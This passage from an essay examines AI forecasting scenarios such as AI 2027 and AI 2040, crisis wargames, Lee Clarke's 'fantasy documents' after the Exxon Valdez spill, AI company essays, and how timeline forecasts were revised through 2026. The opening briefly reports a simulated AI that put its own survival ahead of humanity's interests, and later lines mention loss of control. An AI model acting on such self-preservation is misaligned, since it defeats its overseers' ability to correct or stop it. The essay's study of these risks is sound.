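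In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes one run of such a simulation. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two of them played the US president and chief of staff, and one played the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

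Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have ended in a world war. The team says many players found the exercise helpful for thinking about AGI, and Adler's title makes his own view clear. But he had commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, so he already knew its argument. Nobody appears to have measured whether players acted differently afterwards.

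An exercise creates common knowledge more reliably than a web page because the players watch one another react to the same events. A congressional aide who has played opposite an OpenAI researcher knows that the researcher has thought about a model being stolen. But this knowledge stays mostly among the players, and 30 games with 14 players each would reach only 420 people.

Other groups have adopted the format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how animal advocates ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it to plan their movement's strategy. Players took roles such as meat companies and funders. RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three such exercises, in which senior officials from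 Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. These exercises drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, so officials can rehearse a crisis together without adopting anyone's story of what will happen and when.

The starting point of a scenario exercise decides what people practise. Everyone who plays the *AI 2027* exercise practises for a close race with a stolen model, not for a decade of slow progress in which AI gradually takes over office work.

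### Planning careers and grants around a date

People who never meet also coordinate through shared timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has little reason to start a six-year doctorate, and a donor who agrees should spend sooner. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and the organisation made AI risk one of its main causes. In March 2025 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, announced that it would focus on AGI, largely because AGI by 2030 seemed plausible. *AI 2027* came out about two weeks later, so it reinforced a plan that parts of the field had already made.

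When people plan around a shared date, a training programme can finish when employers expect to hire, and donors can fund the projects its graduates will join. But researchers choosing what to work on, unlike the chipmaker and its supplier, often do better by choosing differently from one another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2030, a 30% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 25% chance of arriving later. If 100 researchers all plan for the most likely period, nobody prepares for the 55% chance that AGI comes after 2030. People who favour short timelines reply that an early arrival leaves the least time to prepare, and that work for later dates can wait. That is a good reason to assign more than 45 of the researchers to the early case, but not all 100, because some of the work for the 2030s, such as training specialists or developing new theory,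 has to start years ahead.

The chip industry's plans had a similar gap. The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology, so a company that followed it closely would have learned little about alternatives.

### When a company announces a date

In October 2025 OpenAI made two internal goals public: an AI that works as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. Unlike most forecasters, a company that publishes a date can spend money to meet it. The date also lets staff, investors and suppliers know when to be ready, as the chip roadmap did.

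A rival that reads OpenAI's timeline and expects the company to have automated researchers by March 2028 has a reason to aim for the same month, even if every company would prefer a later one. Flamm describes a similar trap among chipmakers. There is no sign that OpenAI took its dates from *AI 2027*, whose own dates are earlier.

AI companies may find it legally harder to slow down together than to speed up together. Regulators are normally suspicious when competitors coordinate, but American law gave registered research consortia such as SEMATECH limited protection from antitrust rules. Companies that agreed to release weaker products or delay releases would probably need explicit government permission.

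### *AI 2040* as a bid for an agreement

*AI 2040* offers a slower plan for people to settle on. The AI Futures Project says it wants to advocate for something actually good, and that "if enough people do likewise, it can happen". Its launch post calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". American and Chinese officials may each assume that the other side would never accept a deal, and so never propose one. A detailed account of a deal that works gives both sides something specific to discuss.

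The table of profits can also describe two governments, if "two years" becomes "slow down" and "three years" becomes "race". Each government gets 4 if both slow down and 3 if both race, and a government that slows down alone gets 0. The outcome then depends on what a government gets by racing while the other slows down. If it gets 2, because it would probably lose control of its own AI, then an agreement to slow down is an equilibrium, and a text that led each government to expect the other to sign could help bring it about. If it gets 5, because the winner would dominate the world, each government will race whatever the other does.

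*AI 2040* therefore also argues about the payoffs of racing and of making a deal. It warns that humans would probably lose control in a race, and it proposes public AI research and verification so that a country that cheated would soon be caught. These arguments matter more than the story, because a fictional deal that succeeds will not persuade a reader who thinks the winner of a race could safely control superintelligence.

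Many critics find such a deal implausible. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, Csaba Tóth praised the scenario's detail but doubted its politics. He argued that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands, while a government that didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. The second half of this argument is strong, but the first is weaker, because governments leave nuclear power stations and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses in private hands under strict rules. Even if Tóth is right about both, governments that had taken over their AI companies could still make a deal.

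Doubts about plausibility are especially harmful to a plan meant as a focal point, because each government will follow it only if it expects the other to. A widespread belief that China would never agree makes American agreement less likely, and vice versa. One detailed story is unlikely to overcome that. *AI 2040*'s introduction credits conversations with experts at American AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists, but mentions no Chinese participants. Mont Fleur brought opponents together, but Kahane still thought the absence of the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenting party, had weakened it.

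### Who benefits when others coordinate?

A plan that helps people coordinate can disadvantage those who had no part in choosing it. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates set up the chip roadmaps and managed them skilfully, which strengthened Intel against its competitors until the mid-2010s. Computer buyers still gained from faster and cheaper chips.

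Bond criticizes South Africa's scenario exercises more harshly, arguing that they drew in the ANC's leaders and left dissidents out. Galer reports a related criticism, that the market-friendly policies of those years benefited business and Black professionals while the poorest 40% of households became worse off. Mont Fleur may have had little to do with this outcome, but if it did help settle economic policy, those households had more at stake than most of its participants.

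The same question arises for AI. The AI Futures Project lists past players from AI companies, Congress and the press, but mentions no one whose job AI might take. Under *AI 2040*, countries with little say in the deal would have to live with limits agreed between Washington and Beijing. In return, public research would help companies elsewhere catch up with the leaders.

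## When do scenarios reassure, and whom?

People outside an agreement, or living near a dangerous industry, often have to trust that the people involved can cope. Companies and governments publish plans partly to earn that trust. The American sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy document" for a plan that can't work as written but makes an organisation look in control. His best-known example included a scenario almost identical to the accident that followed.

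### The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, which represented the seven oil companies that owned the trans-Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the first response. Its contingency plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill in the Sound. In *A Report to the President* (1989), the US Department of Transportation and Environmental Protection Agency called this scenario "remarkably similar" to the real spill.

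Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, interviewing officials and collecting documents. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* compares the plan with what happened. In the scenario, the waves are under two feet high and the wind blows at five knots. The wind is stronger in the plan's other scenario, which covers a spill one-fiftieth the size. Every agency understands its role, and booms (floating barriers that hold oil in place) and skimmers (machines that lift it off the water) arrive within five hours.

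On the night of the spill, Alyeska's only barge for carrying boom was empty, and loading it caused a ten-hour delay. Alaska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, when the spill required nearly 500,000. By the third day, 70-mile-an-hour winds kept ships and aircraft away.

The scenario also gave figures for where the oil would end up. The table compares them with the state of Alaska's figures for the real spill, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stability Left to Time and Nature in Exxon Valdez Spill*.

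| What became of the oil | In the scenario | In the real spill |
|---|---|---|
| Crews recovered it | 65% | 25%, counting water mixed into the oil |
| It evaporated | 15% | 30% |
| It dispersed or stayed in the environment | 20% | 44% unaccounted for |

In the plan's smaller scenario, crews protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. For several days after the real spill, no major organisation protected it. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan, and saved the bay.

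Clarke had been studying plans for nuclear war. In the public library at Valdez, where the pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil industry employee that the plans "read like fantasy documents". He tells the story in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press), which he wrote during the BP spill of 2010.

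### How to tell a fantasy document from a working plan

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), which grew out of this research, Clarke argues that organisations use such plans to convince people that dangerous systems are safe. The book also covers plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and to deliver the mail after a nuclear war. In a review, Guillén (2001) recalls members of Congress asking the Postal Service who would be left to write letters.

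Clarke does not think planning is useless, and he contrasts the Alaskan plan with better ones. His accounts point to five differences.

| | A working plan | Alyeska's plan for a large spill |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Uses methods that have worked against the same kind of disaster | Stretched methods for small spills on sheltered water to a huge one |
| Conditions | Allows for bad weather and confused people | Assumed calm seas and flawless communication |
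| Means | Promises what the staff and equipment can deliver | Relied on dispersant and aircraft that were mostly elsewhere |
| Detail | Gives staff steps to rehearse, as nuclear operators do in simulators | Covered the response in about two pages |
| Audience | The people who will carry it out | Regulators and the public |

The contrast in rehearsal is less sharp than Clarke suggests. The US Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency found that Alyeska had held several of the exercises its plan required, but had made too little use of the criticism that followed them.

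Clarke also rejects the simple explanation that Alyeska was greedy. State regulators had insisted on the large scenario over the company's objections. Alyeska wrote it, adding that such a spill was "highly unlikely", and the regulators approved it. Companies will probably write a plan for something nobody can control if regulators demand one. Guillén considers Clarke's account an advance on theories in which elites simply deceive everybody else, because he explains fantasy documents as the result of conflicts among companies, agencies, courts and protesters.

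Brown and Eriksson (2008) observe in *A plan for (certain) failure* that emergency plans reassure the organisations that write them as well as policymakers and the public. When Clyde Robbins, a Coast Guard vice-admiral, heard about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, he said it was impossible, because "we have the perfect system".

### Did the plan make people complacent?

Some people in Alaska thought the plan was basically sound and that Alyeska had carried it out badly. The water was calm for two days, and nobody moved quickly. *Contingency planning for crisis management* (2011) gives a general reason to take this view seriously: so much else affects a crisis that the quality of a plan does not determine the quality of the response. Clarke answers that there was too little dispersant, and he doubts that any amount of boom could have held a slick that size. That seems enough to show that this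 plan would have failed even if carried out well, but not that a bad response proves a plan was a fantasy.

According to a defence of the plan in the records of the Alaska State Legislature, however, everyone who reviewed the plan knew that even a 4,000-barrel spill in ideal conditions would put oil on the shore. If so, the regulators weren't fooled into thinking a spill would be harmless. But they had also approved a scenario in which only 5% of 200,000 barrels stayed in the environment, so they may still have expected far too much of the cleanup.

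Guillén raises the most important difficulty, which is that Clarke's account seems inconsistent. Clarke sometimes suggests that fantasy documents have no effect, because organisations carry on exactly as before, but elsewhere he argues that they do harm, because people who believe in the plan become less watchful. Guillén suspects that they do harm but wanted better evidence.

In Alaska, the evidence that the spill plans made people complacent is thin. The two federal agencies wrote that the plans had an "unreal quality" and "arguably" fed complacency, but they also blamed the record of more than 8,700 oil shipments through the Sound without a serious accident. Those twelve quiet years could have made people complacent without any plan. Alyeska cut back its dedicated spill team in the early 1980s, which fits either explanation. Clarke has stronger evidence that the plan could not work, since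 anyone can compare its promises with the equipment in stock.

### Essays by the heads of AI companies

Clarke's tests apply to promises about what an organisation will do in a disaster. The closest match in AI is probably a company's safety policy, which lists the safeguards it will adopt when its models reach certain abilities. Essays by company heads, by contrast, mostly describe benefits and contain no emergency procedure that could fail as Alyeska's did.

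Barkett compared two essays published within weeks of each other, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (2024) and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which relates the wording, framing and omissions of a text to the writer's position. Barkett read each essay separately and then compared them, looking for a structure they share even though Altman's is short and declarative and Amodei's is long and careful.

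Amodei writes that he had said little about AI's benefits until then, partly because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists and partly because he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets. He then predicts an end to most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett calls this disclaimer followed by grand predictions "self-exemption". Altman runs through the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages to reach the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", leaving out the companies and investors who chose to bet on it.

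Altman raises the risk of job losses, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei's essay mentions Anthropic only twice, but readers can hardly imagine reaching the future it describes without a company like Anthropic.

These moves could reassure a reader by suggesting that the change is natural, that its harms will pass and that a thoughtful person is in charge. But this is Barkett's interpretation, and parts of it are strained. Barkett rejects the reply that Amodei is simply hedging, as careful writers do, arguing that his admissions don't narrow the claims that follow, but some do. Amodei lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI, including the slowness of the physical world and a shortage of data. With these limits in mind, he guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, while staying open to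 much more. Barkett also reads him as presenting the triumph of democracy as inevitable, though Amodei's own phrase is "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

The method also makes it hard for an essay to pass, because it treats ignoring a risk as an omission and admitting one as a way of absorbing it into the optimistic story. A useful check would be to apply the same reading to optimistic essays about AI by people who don't run AI companies. If the same moves appear there, they are probably common in optimistic essays generally.

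### What the essays argue, and how readers took them

The essays also make claims that can be true or false. Altman argues that deep learning improves predictably with more computing power and data, so enough investment could bring superintelligence within "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, reported this as sooner than many people expected. Counted from September 2024, 2,000 days is March 2030 and 3,000 days is December 2032.

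According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman's essay also warns that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out over AI and it could become a tool for the rich. He proposes making computing power cheap and abundant, which OpenAI also needs. The warning may still be correct, and a reader can assess it by asking whether cheaper computing power would spread AI's benefits.

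Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is more openly soothing. He wrote that people are close to building superintelligence and that so far it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity and what the future of AI*, 2025). A sceptic could answer that the years before a dangerous system arrives would also feel fairly ordinary.

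A close reading like Barkett's doesn't show how readers respond, and published reactions to "The Intelligence Age" were mixed. In *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, McKay reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a victory lap and wondered whether it was premature, and that TechCrunch called it speculative. McKay saw conviction in it. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether it was meant to help close a funding round. These are professional commentators, whose work includes looking for motives. The companies' own staff and recruits are probably more likely to take comfort, because they have a personal reason to hope their work will do good, but nobody seems to have asked them.

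### *AI as Normal Technology*

The most developed argument against imminent superintelligence is "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, predict the foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it.

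Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that forecasters often treat as one: inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to use the product. Each happens at its own speed. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital, for example, needs evidence that a system is reliable before letting it make decisions. Adoption also takes reorganisation. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think people can keep control of it with tools such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

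AI's abilities have grown very quickly since then, which casts more doubt on the essay's expectations about what AI will be able to do than on its claims about how fast people adopt it. The argument about adoption is also weakest for AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research the day they finish it, without waiting for hospitals or factories. The explosive progress in *AI 2027* begins with AI companies using their systems this way.

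A worker who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" can expect time to adjust, and a regulator can expect familiar methods to work. That comfort has no bearing on whether factories really took decades to adapt, or whether AI will follow the same pattern. Clarke faulted Alyeska's plan because the dispersant wasn't there, not because the plan was comforting, and a critic of the essay needs evidence of the same kind. The comfort does affect how much to infer from the essay's popularity, since some readers will have welcomed it for reasons unrelated to its evidence.

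A slower forecast may not comfort people. Menon and Zhang tested three forecast dates, and only the latest clearly raised worry about jobs.

### Where the two camps agree

Anyone who reads "AI as Normal Technology" as permission to do nothing has to ignore what Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, published later. In 2025 the AI Futures Project first answered the essay with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which argued among other things that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

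The five agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that it might not arrive in the 2020s. They wanted AI companies to be more transparent, and they wanted governments to get better at tracking what those companies do and to watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its own research to an extreme degree. They thought that making AI reliably do what its developers intend was an unsolved problem, and that AI should not control critical systems.

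The two sides still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is near and how quickly a capable system would gain real power. An official who finds Narayanan and Kapoor more convincing still has a good deal to do from the list both sides support. The statement's policy points are also better evidence of what is worth doing than either side's recommendations alone, because they came from people who had publicly disagreed.

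### Can an alarming scenario reassure?

Clarke's remedy for fantasy documents was to think seriously about the worst case, which the two federal agencies also recommended. The race ending of *AI 2027* takes the worst case seriously. But a frightening story can still comfort people who would otherwise not know what to fear.

*AI 2027* has four features that might reassure readers. Each event leads to the next, and the events have dates. A small committee makes the crucial choice, whereas in reality the direction of AI may depend on thousands of engineers, investors and officials who never face one decisive vote. In one ending, the committee acts in time. *AI 2040* goes further, since its whole story is about governments that act. The AI Futures Project also published a post called "What you can do about AI 2027", so worried readers could find a role for themselves.

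Guillén's account of Clarke's theory suggests why this might work. He thinks the book's key contribution is its argument that fantasy documents turn uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, into a risk that people feel able to accept. Planners do this by treating an unfamiliar disaster like a familiar one, as when electric utilities base their plans for a nuclear accident on their plans for storms. A scenario writer does something similar by assigning an unprecedented event to a particular month and attaching running figures to it. When Vance answered a question about losing control of AI by talking about China, he too turned from an unfamiliar danger to a familiar rival, though he may have thought China was the bigger problem.

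All of this is interpretation, and the nearest evidence suggests the opposite, since readers of Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet came away gloomier about AI. But that study did not measure whether readers felt more or less in control. To find out, a researcher could give one group the race ending, another both endings, and a third an unordered list of the same dangers, then ask everyone how anxious they felt and how much they thought people could still do. The answer would probably depend on how worried readers already were. *AI 2027* is mostly bad news for someone who had never worried about AI, but someone who already lay awake over it might be relieved to find that the problem can be laid out clearly and that other people are working on it.

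Stories in which the AI does everything offer a different kind of comfort. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that describing AI systems as independent agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and deploy them. This point about responsibility doesn't depend on Rehak's view that today's systems are merely tools, which looks dated. A company might prefer a story about a machine that escapes to one about managers who cut corners. The criticism applies less to *AI 2027* than to most scenarios, because its disaster follows from a decision that people at a company and in government make together.

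Exercises can reassure the people who take part in them. Someone who has spent a day rehearsing an AI crisis may feel, and may be, better prepared for one. British law requires emergency responders to hold regular exercises, according to *The myth of preparedness*. Reports written afterwards can also reassure. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that someone in authority has "done something" about a disaster.

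Alyeska's exercises are a warning, because the company held them and changed too little. If a government has rehearsed losing control of an AI system, the useful question is what it bought, rewrote or practised again as a result. An official who can name a shortage the exercise exposed, and say when the government fixed it, has much better reason to feel reassured than one who can only say that the exercise took place.

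## What happens to a scenario's influence when its dates are revised?

People frightened by an early date may relax when the author moves it back. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In November 2025 he wrote that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Critics declared the scenario dead, and newspapers reported that an expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. A year later his team announced that runaway AI progress would probably begin in 2027 after all.

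### The dates, from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project keeps a public record of its forecasts. The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, which they define as AI that matches top human experts. The April 2026 dates apply the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
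| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models published with the scenario, adjusted by judgement |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
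| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Part of the delay in 2025 came from mistakes. The team's first model assumed that AI would speed up AI research well before it could fully automate coding. In a later note to their *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) disclosed a bug that exaggerated this effect. In their example, the code multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 when it should have used 1.87. The error made one model's median about nine months too early. Lifland had never fully trusted the models, which gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030.

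By April 2026 the evidence pointed toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied heavily on METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and they cut their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his bar for AI taking over coding, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

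The largest revision came in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of progress that fast was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All six now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

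### Moving the milestone as well as the date

The team also changed what it was forecasting. In April 2025 the headline milestone was the superhuman coder. A company met it if it could run 30 times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Later forecasts used a lower bar, the "automated coder", which AI passes when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November 2026 headline is about a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder than coding because research also takes judgement about what to investigate.

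The "2027" in the scenario's title and the "2027" in the November update refer to different things, and the second is the stronger claim about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo's forecasts for the researcher milestone alone moved by about a year in under three months. In August he gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The assumptions behind the dates changed too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the team admitted that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its published materials implied that they did, but some members had been assuming the opposite. Every forecast since then has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for new laws that slow AI would now give an earlier date without having changed their mind about AI. If governments do slow AI down, perhaps because of warnings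 like these, nobody will be able to score the new dates directly.

### "Officially been postponed"

Marcus announced that the "AI 2027 doomsday scenario" had "officially been postponed" by its co-creator. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, was angry at having been, in Marcus's paraphrase, "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also complained that popular podcasts had promoted the scenario while refusing to let him reply.

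The authors answered that they had never been confident in 2027. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed errors in coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some articles had compared the old modal year with a new median and attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site labelled them as Lifland's.

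The authors were right on the facts. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years when Marcus wrote, not three, and the later medians were public from the first day. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander told readers to think of the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", which is consistent with 2027 as the modal year.

Krishnan still had a reasonable complaint about how the forecast was presented, though not about the forecast itself. The team put the year in the title and the medians in a footnote, and conceded afterwards that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. An official who had heard of the scenario from colleagues or podcasts would have heard the year but not the medians.

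Besides saying that people had misheard a date, Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's median of "around 2030" means roughly even odds by then, which is short of agreement. Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029, so this claim is itself a confident forecast.

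### What the 2026 revisions do to each side

If Kokotajlo's move to a later date was a reason to believe Marcus's view, his move back to an earlier one is a reason to doubt it. Marcus could consistently give Kokotajlo's opinions little weight in either direction, but then the postponement never supported Marcus. His arguments about the scenario's thin logic and the limits of current methods have to be judged without it.

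In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly. The forecast in Todd's own March 2025 article, which readers accused of believing company hype, was too slow as well. These results don't prove that AGI will arrive by 2029, but they weaken the claim that the scenario's readers fell for a fantasy.

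The authors haven't been vindicated either. "After all", in the title of their November post, suggests that the scenario was right about 2027, but that year has not begun. The team has been surprised twice, first by slow progress and then by fast progress that its model had rated very unlikely. The authors wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain errors. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028, and most of the change in their forecast rests on METR's estimate for one company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually takes short timelines seriously, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) also worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people were overreacting.

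Good forecasters should revise in both directions. If they could tell in advance that their next revision would be toward a later date, they should already have moved it. By that standard, the worrying part of the team's record comes before the scenario. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 that November and 2027 by late 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in 2025. Both revised in one direction for years, and by much more than the delay that made headlines.

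### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Anyone can check the parts of AI 2027 that fall in 2025 and most of 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measurable quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading company's valuation went from $300 billion to $500 billion in two months. OpenAI took about six months, so its pace was roughly a third.

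Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and its takeoff fills 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August.

| In the scenario | In reality |
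|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Personal-assistant agents struggle in 2025 while coding agents transform their field | Both happened |
| China's best company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, by one index |
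| China pools its AI research under state direction in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | The authors doubt it, since AI agents could still get past the companies' defences |

The authors also counted their forecast of AI's public salience among their misses. It was their largest error by the survey they had chosen, though they now think that survey was a poor choice. They did their grading in August, too early to assess the chapter on late 2026, in which the stock market rises 30% over the year and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

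FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published an outside review of the scenario a year on. Its forecasters had contributed to the original timelines and had been the most sceptical of the group. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found "an unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events. In the story, the model's hacking skill is a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and it restricted the model to about 40 organisations. In the story, the Pentagon also scales up contracts with the leading company. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, earlier than in the story. FutureSearch still moved its own date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

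One of FutureSearch's parallels is much looser. In the scenario, the government sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" inside the leading company in 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. A federal judge blocked that decision. Both cases involve a government treating concern about safety as disloyalty, but the scenario describes individuals losing their jobs, while the Pentagon's decision was about a contractor losing its customers. A generous reader could match many events to a story this way.

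### Why the score depends on the scorer

FutureSearch admitted that a story is hard to evaluate, because nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they came. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading shows that putting numbers on the story doesn't remove the difficulty. Their 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median individual prediction is 84%. They explained why they preferred the lowest figure, but a less scrupulous author could have chosen a higher one.

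The length of task that AI can complete is an even clearer case. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error and was the only version readers could see. The same measurements therefore put the scenario either roughly on schedule or about a third behind, depending on whether they are compared with the original model or the published curve.

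How a delay is framed matters too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that events were only about a month behind the scenario, because every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But the scenario was only six months old by then, so events had moved at about 83% of its pace, covering five months of story in six. At that rate, the remaining years would take about 20% longer than the scenario describes.

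An average can also hide a failure on the most important measure. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the scenario's plot, the team's own estimate was only 17% of what it had predicted. A team member replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast. By November the team was arguing that the speedup had run five months ahead of the scenario. Much of this change may be real, but the scenario's figures cover only improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, while METR's estimate covers all progress.

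A good score for 2025 and 2026 is weaker evidence about 2027 than it seems, because the scenario's early chapters mostly extend trends. According to the scenario, uncertainty rises sharply once AI begins to speed up its own development, and this stage could go up to about five times slower or faster than described. Other forecasters worked from much the same trends, and they largely shared the scenario's errors in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters in general overestimated AI's performance on that year's benchmarks and predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue.

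### *Situational Awareness* and the shared miss on China

Aschenbrenner's central claim, that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible, remains open for another year and looks better than it did when critics were celebrating the delay to *AI 2027*. Dubach found most of the essays' technology claims on track in May 2026. One exception is openly released models, which Aschenbrenner expected to fall behind as the leading labs kept their methods secret, but the best of them have stayed within months of the frontier. He also expected a big technology company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The closest was at roughly $60 billion in March, so even without further growth, his forecast would have been too high by less than a factor of two.

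Vance and the members of the House committee responded far more readily to the rivalry with China than to the claims about how AI would improve, although China is the subject on which both documents did worst. In each, the Chinese state recognises what AGI would mean and strongly backs an effort to catch up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this awakening does not seem to have happened, and FutureSearch counted China's absence as evidence against its having a major role. An awakening could still come, or be under way in secret.

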